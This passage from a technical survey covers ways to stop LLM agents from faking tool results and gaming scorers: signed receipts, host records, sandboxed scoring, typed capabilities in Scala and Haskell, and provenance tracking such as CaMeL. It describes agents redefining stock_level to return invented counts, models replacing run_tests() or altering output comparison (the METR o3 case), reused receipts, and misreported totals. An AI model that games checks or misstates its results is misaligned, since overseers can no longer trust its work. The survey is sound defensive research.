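To check a claim, the host needs to know which tool result the claim depends on. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that creates a receipt for every tool call. The receipt contains an identifier, the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. (A hash is a short code computed from data, and it changes if the data changes.) NabaOS signs the receipt with a secret key that the model does not have, so the model cannot produce a valid receipt for a call that never happened.

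A signature matters most when a receipt leaves the host and comes back. If the host keeps the receipts, it can look up the identifier and use the stored result.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 invented scenarios, 1,200 of which contained a deliberate error. The system detected 94.2% of references to calls that had not happened and 87.6% of wrong counts. The claims were in ordinary prose, which software has to interpret before checking them. A host that requires answers in fixed fields avoids much of that difficulty.

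Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Actions with Receipts* that someone can move genuine evidence between claims, actions or runs. For example, an agent could cite a real receipt for 80 nuts in a claim about bolts, or cite yesterday's count of bolts as if it were today's. The host therefore has to check that the receipt's item and run match the claim, as well as checking its identifier.

The receipt should also record whether the tool ran and whether it succeeded. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) distinguishes calls the host rejected before running from calls that ran and failed. This matters for an action such as `reorder`, because a call that timed out might have placed an order, while a rejected call cannot have.

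*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) combines several of these checks. An agent can finish only if every required part of its answer cites a successful tool result about the right subject and period. The verifier then recalculates the answer from the cited results, using a fixed set of operations such as sums, differences and rankings. If the recalculated value does not match, the agent has to continue.

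This verifier accepted none of the 288 faulty answers in a test, while an existing method, which decides when an agent should stop, accepted 252. Liu designed the faults to match the requirements the verifier checks, so the result does not show how the verifier would handle unexpected ones. One type of fault changed a correct value after the tool had returned it. For example, a program might receive 12 and submit 100. Without the recalculation step, the verifier accepted all 36 answers of that type.

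Liu also tested the method on agents that started with incomplete evidence. None of 66 runs ended with an unsupported answer, compared with 40 of 66 under a controller based on the existing method. The stricter rule did not reduce supported answers, which occurred in 97 of 132 runs, compared with 92 for the controller. All the tasks used artificial data, so the benefit in ordinary use could differ.

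### Applying the checks to the warehouse

In the warehouse, the host could give each stock count an identifier and require that identifier for an order:

```python
records = {}    # on the host, empty at the start of each run

def stock_level(item):
    count = read_database(item)
    record = f"r{len(records) + 1}"
    records[record] = {"item": item, "count": count}
    return json.dumps({"count": count, "record": record})

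def reorder(item, record):
    found = records.get(record)
    if found is None or found["item"] != item:
        return "refused: no matching stock check"
    if found["count"] >= 20:
        return "refused: enough in stock"
    place_order(item)
    return "ordered"
```

The program supplies the identifier of a count, but not the count itself. If it invents a count of 3 for nuts, it has no record to cite. If it cites the record for bolts, the host rejects the order because the items do not match. Guessing an identifier such as `r1` would not help, because the host uses the real count stored there. The host should also accept each record only once; otherwise, a program that reran after an error could place the same order twice.

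The refusals return a message because the agent must be told that nothing happened. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that holds back an agent's effects until it has checked them. The monitor reports refusals to the agent for the same reason.

These checks do not catch the original failure. A program that believes there are 100 bolts never calls `reorder`, so the host has no request to refuse. The host needs another check before it accepts the agent's work as finished:

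```python
def finish(items):    # the items come from the task, not the program
    report = {}
    for item in items:
        counts = [r["count"] for r in records.values() if r["item"] == item]
        if not counts:
            return f"not finished: no stock check for {item}"
        report[item] = counts[-1]
    return report
```

When the program calls the false `stock_level`, the host has no record for bolts, so it returns a message to the model that the work is not finished. The host should also restore the stub, or the next attempt could call the false version again. Once the program calls the real tool, the host uses the 12 from its own records in the report, regardless of what number the program submits. It can then detect that the count is below 20 and that nobody has ordered bolts.

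The host could apply a rule this simple without a model. The approach is more useful when the model decides what to look up and the host fills in the numbers. If the task is to decide which supplier seems least reliable, the host can check the delivery dates the agent cites, but not the agent's judgement. Basu's system labels such a conclusion as an inference so that readers can distinguish it from a tool result.

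Genuine records can also be wrong. If the database contains an old count, the host will return it. *ConfGuard* (2026) gives agents that maintain industrial machines an added check that a value is physically consistent with a model of the machine. A warehouse could similarly reject a count of −5 from a faulty scanner, even though the count came from the real tool.

### Keeping the scorer away from the code it scores

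Isolation works better for scoring than for tools, because the host makes the call. In the experiment by Wong and colleagues, a model could replace `run_tests()` because the pipeline ran whichever version the answer defined. A scorer in a separate process can avoid this:

```python
passed = 0
for case in cases:    # in the scoring process
    answer = run_in_sandbox(solution, case.input)
    if answer == case.expected:
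        passed += 1
```

If the solution defines its own `run_tests()`, nothing calls it. The solution also cannot skip the comparison, because the scorer does the comparison after receiving the answer. The o3 model that METR tested changed how Python compared its output with the correct answer, but here such a change would affect only the sandbox.

The sandbox should send the answer to the scorer as plain data, such as a number or a list in JSON. Some Python methods of transferring objects can run code when the receiving process loads them, which would let the solution run code inside the scorer. The scorer should calculate the score itself rather than accept a message from the sandbox that all tests passed. If the score depends on speed, the scorer should also measure the time.

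Separate processes do not help if the solution can change the scorer's files. By default, DSPy copies changes to writable files in the sandbox back to the originals after a program runs. If a developer made the test-case file writable, a solution could change the expected answers before the scorer read them. The sandbox should receive only the input for each test, and the scorer should keep its code and expected answers where the solution cannot read or change them.

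In the live test in Liu's experiment, each tool call ran in a new process without network access, credentials or permission to write lasting files. Liu included a task only if two independent programs agreed on its correct answer. The software stored results in a chain where each record depended on the previous one, making later changes easier to detect.

These measures stop a solution from changing the scorer, but they don't strengthen weak tests. If the tests contain only two cases, a solution can pass by hard-coding the two answers.

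### What isolation costs

Every tool call has to cross between processes and wait for a reply. The delay may not matter for one database query, but a loop that calls a tool once for each of 5,000 items makes 5,000 round trips. A tool that accepts a list of items would need only one.

Checking the results takes extra time too. Basu's receipts added less than 15 milliseconds to each response, while independent checks of web pages and calculations added 200 to 500 milliseconds. The stricter stopping rule used an average of 4,653 more tokens per run than the controller in Liu's experiment, added about 2.3 seconds of waiting for the model, and cost about a quarter of a cent more. Much of this increase came from sending the agent back to continue its work.

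Data also has to change form to cross the boundary, a step called serialisation. In a Python sandbox from HubSpot, arguments and results cross as JSON, and the sandbox fetches any result larger than 1 MiB in pieces. JSON has no type for dates, so a delivery date arrives as text, and the program has to convert it back.

DSPy describes converting large tables into code on every turn as "wasteful and lossy". RLM can instead send a table into the sandbox once, rebuild it there and keep it for later turns. The program then works on a copy, so correcting a row doesn't change the host's table unless the program sends the correction back.

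Some objects, such as an open database connection, can't be passed from the host's process to the program's, so the program has to request each query through a tool. A tool also can't easily call a function that the program has written, for example to sort stock by a custom rule. DSPy's interpreter raises an error if a tool tries to run code in the same sandbox while the program is waiting for the tool's reply. The developer would have to add the sorting rule to the tool or let the program sort the results itself.

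## Can types and capabilities rule it out?

Ordinary types cannot rule out overwriting, because a false `stock_level` can have the same type as the real one. In a stricter design, the host returns each real count in a type that generated code cannot create, and `reorder` accepts only that type, so a program cannot place an order based on an invented count.

A type is a kind of value, such as a whole number (`Int`) or text (`String`). In a statically typed language such as Scala or Haskell, the compiler checks before the program runs that every function receives and returns the right types. Python detects most such mistakes only when it runs the faulty line.

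### A gap for the model to fill

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, apply this check to code that a model writes while a program is running. A developer writes a program in Scala and leaves gaps for the model:

```scala
val count: Int = agent("find out how many bolts are in stock")
```

When the program reaches this line, LACUNA sends the model the request, the expected type (`Int`), the surrounding code, and the names available at that point with their types. The model writes Scala code, and the compiler checks it as if the developer had typed it there. If the code passes, it runs and its result becomes `count`. If it fails, the model receives the compiler's error messages and tries again, up to a limit.

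A tool is any function the developer has made available at the gap. The compiler rejects code that calls a missing function, passes a number to a tool that takes text, or returns text where the gap requires a number.

The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the model's code would subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and then return a value of the wrong type. The compiler rejects the code before any of it runs, so the balance is still 100.

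Writing the code in Scala would prevent some of the accidents that Python allows. A Python program with the line `stock_level = stock_level("bolts")` replaced its `stock_level` function with a number, ordered bolts, and then crashed at its next stock check. Scala's compiler does not let a program assign a value to a function. It also rejects code that declares a new variable called `stock_level` and later calls it, because a number is not a function. In either case the program never runs, so it places no order.

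### Task success with typed code

Zhao and colleagues compared LACUNA with ordinary JSON tool calls on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. The table shows what share of 392 tasks DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved.

| Type of task | JSON tool calls | LACUNA |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 80.9% | 58.8% |
| Airline | 75.5% | 70.0% |
| Telecom | 100.0% | 88.6% |
| Telecom workflow | 95.4% | 83.3% |
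| All tasks | 90.0% | 76.0% |

LACUNA trailed in every group and by 14 percentage points overall, although the paper calls these results "on par". With a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, LACUNA solved 29.1% of tasks, compared with 33.2% for JSON.

The compiler rejected 22.4% of DeepSeek's code on the retail tasks, and the model rewrote code about seven times per task. For Gemini, the rejection rate ranged from 3.2% on retail to 89% on telecom. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models write Scala worse than Python partly because their training data contains less Scala.

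Something other than the type check may have lowered the scores, because LACUNA also replaces JSON calls with code and runs the conversation in its own way. An earlier system from the same research group, TACIT, kept a conventional agent loop and changed only how the agent acted. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of TACIT with three models on the retail and airline tasks. Typed Scala scored higher than JSON calls in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 3.7 points, and less than 8% of the code needed a retry. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, the one model tested fixed 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with its usual tools. Agents can therefore use typed code with little or no loss in task success, at least when their models write it well.

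### A false function with the right type

The warehouse program translates easily into Scala:

```scala
def stock_level(item: String): Int = 100

if stock_level("bolts") < 20 then reorder("bolts")
```

LACUNA allows generated code to define its own functions. The false `stock_level` takes text and returns a whole number, as the real one does, so the compiler accepts it. The program runs and skips the order. If the false function had returned the text "100", the comparison with 20 would have failed the type check. Ordinary type checking therefore catches a false function only when its types don't fit the way the program uses it.

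Zhao and colleagues present this kind of replacement as a useful feature. In a long session, an agent can improve one of its functions by defining another with the same name and signature, and later calls use the new version. Calls in turn 9 could also use a false `stock_level` defined in turn 2. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the general limitation that "well-typed is not correct."

### A count that only the host can issue

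The compiler can do more if a value's type also shows where the value came from. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) built such a system, ELBA, in Haskell. One of their agents compiles bibliographies whose entries must all come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that fetches an entry returns it in a type called `Trusted`, and the function that writes to the bibliography accepts only `Trusted` entries. The library hides the constructor, the operation that creates `Trusted` values, so generated code can sort and filter entries but cannot make one up. A separate rule stops the code from writing to the file any other way.

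The warehouse could use the same method. This sketch is in Scala:

```scala
object Warehouse:    // trusted code
  final class StockReading private[Warehouse] (val item: String, val count: Int)

  private def readDatabase(item: String): Int = ...
  private def placeOrder(item: String): Unit = ...

  def stock_level(item: String): StockReading =
    new StockReading(item, readDatabase(item))

  def reorder(reading: StockReading): Unit =
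    if reading.count < 20 then placeOrder(reading.item)
```

The words `private[Warehouse]` mean that only code inside `Warehouse` can create a `StockReading`. Suppose the model's program tries to order nuts on an invented count of 3:

```scala
def stock_level(item: String): Int = 3

reorder(stock_level("nuts"))    // rejected: an Int is not a StockReading
```

The model could change its function to return a `StockReading`, but the function couldn't create one with `new StockReading("nuts", 3)` because the constructor is private. The function could return a genuine reading for bolts, but `reorder` takes the item from the reading, so a count of bolts could never trigger an order for nuts.

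This design also accepts harmless redefinitions that a check on names would reject. A caching wrapper passes because it returns genuine readings. A dry-run `reorder` that only prints what it would order also passes, and it runs as the model wrote it.

A genuine reading can be out of date, or a program could use it twice, so the host still has to check for both. Zhou and colleagues suggest that linear types, which limit how many times a program can use a value, could support permissions that work only once.

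A program that skips the order still never needs a `StockReading`. To catch the original failure, the developer can make the reading itself the result that the model has to produce:

```scala
val bolts: StockReading = agent("check how many bolts are in stock")
reorder(bolts)
```

The compiler rejects generated code that returns 100 from its own function. To fill the gap, the code must supply a genuine reading, and the trusted program then decides whether to order. The type does not specify the item, so a reading for nuts would also pass. The host should therefore check that `bolts.item` is "bolts" before continuing. Zhao and colleagues propose refinement types, which add conditions to a type, as a future way to check some such properties in advance.

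Zhou and colleagues tested the bibliography agent on 100 topics, using Claude Sonnet 5. None of its 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier. An ordinary agent with the same model and a web search tool got 19 of 1,002 wrong. That agent wrote its citations partly from memory, while ELBA's agent copied them from the DBLP database. An untyped agent that copied records from DBLP might have done equally well, so the test is weak evidence of how much the type helped. The type does guarantee that every entry came from DBLP, but not that the entry is relevant to the topic.

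### Permission to act

A capability is an unforgeable reference that a program must have to perform a particular action. In TACIT, for example, a program needs one to open files in a folder. Scala's experimental capture checking records in a function's type which capabilities the function can use. The compiler can then reject a program that tries to keep access to a folder after the part of the code allowed to use it ends.

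The warehouse could require a capability for placing orders:

```scala
def reorder(reading: StockReading)(using OrderPermission): Unit
```

The keyword `using` tells the compiler to supply the permission automatically where it is available. The developer could withhold the permission while the agent checks the stock and grant it afterwards. Code without the permission could still define a function called `reorder`, but that function could not reach the ordering system.

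Holding the permission does not make a count true. The capability controls who can act, while `StockReading` controls what evidence the action needs.

TACIT has a type called `Classified` that looks similar to `StockReading`, but its purpose is to keep secret data from leaving the program. When Odersky and colleagues tried to make two models reveal secrets, there were no leaks in 262 trials with `Classified` and 13 in 262 trials without it. But any program can put its own value into `Classified`, so a classified count of 100 may not have come from the database. Odersky and colleagues say that preventing wrong results is not one of their aims.

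Private constructors and capabilities work only if the language blocks ways around them. Scala programs can normally use reflection, which finds and runs code by name, to reach an object's private fields and methods. They can also use unchecked casts to make the compiler treat a value as another type. Scala's safe mode forbids both in generated code. Python offers no comparable protection, because its private names are only a convention and a program can create an object without calling its constructor.

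### Labels that travel with a value

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), which is unrelated to the CAMEL framework, tracks where values come from while a program runs. It is designed to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that an agent reads. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), it labels data by origin and checks each tool call against a policy before allowing it. For example, a warehouse policy could refuse an order unless the count was labeled as coming from the real `stock_level`.

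CaMeL runs a restricted form of Python. Odersky and colleagues, whose own system is an alternative to CaMeL, report that this language has no user-defined functions. That would rule out `def stock_level`, but also a caching wrapper. They also point out that a value loses its label when it enters the model's conversation as text. If the agent reads "12" in one turn and types 12 into its next program, nothing connects the new number to the database. The same happens when a program prints a `StockReading`, although the original remains available if the session keeps its variables.

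Tracking origins can reduce task success. Zhou and colleagues ran ELBA and CaMeL with four recent models on 21 office-chat tasks. CaMeL completed 61 of 84 attempts without its policies and 20 with them. ELBA, which used different policies, completed 64 without them and 37 with them. These policies limit where information can go. For example, an agent that has read an untrusted web page loses some of its permissions. A type like `StockReading` imposes no such limits, so it probably reduces task success much less, but Zhou and colleagues did not measure this.

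### Controlling names instead of values

Nightjar lets a developer put a prompt inside a Python program and share the program's variables with the model. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (Cheng, Weber and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developer marks the variables that the model may read. To read a variable, the model sends a request to a handler in the host. The handler returns the value if the developer marked the variable, and an error otherwise. In 125 test runs, GPT-4.1 requested forbidden variables 70 times, often because it had confused a variable's name with a reference to an object, while Claude Sonnet 4 never requested one.

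The formal design also has a list of variables the model may write. If `stock_level` were not on that list, the handler would block any new value for it, but the model could still put an invented count in a variable it is allowed to write.

The faster version of Nightjar replaces the separate requests for reading and writing variables with requests to run Python code. Cheng and colleagues call its safety mechanisms "not complete" and do not describe a check that would stop such code from redefining a function.

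The reason for loosening the design was practical. On 25 test programs, Claude Sonnet 4 passed 60% of the checks with the restricted requests and 85% with Python, while GPT-4.1 passed 61% and 78%. Some programs needed Python features that the restricted requests could not express, but Sonnet still improved from 69% to 88% on the others. Both models are old, but the results show that a narrow interface can lower the pass rate as well as cause occasional retries.

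### What the developer still has to do

The guarantees cover only code written in this style. If the warehouse still gave the model an older function, `quick_order(item: String)`, a program could order nuts without a reading. Every route to the ordering system has to require a `StockReading`, and a person has to check that it does. For TACIT, the reusable trusted code is about 1,000 lines of Scala, plus a few hundred lines describing the tools for each type of task in τ²-bench. Most agent frameworks are written in Python, so their developers would also have to move the tools, or at least the generated code, to another language.

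A program can also obtain a correct reading and ignore it:

```scala
val reading = stock_level("bolts")
println("There are 100 bolts in stock.")
```

Both lines pass the type check. The reading contains the real count, but nothing connects it to the sentence. As with the host's records, trusted code can fill in the stock figures itself. When the model writes a report in its own words, the compiler can check only that the result is text.
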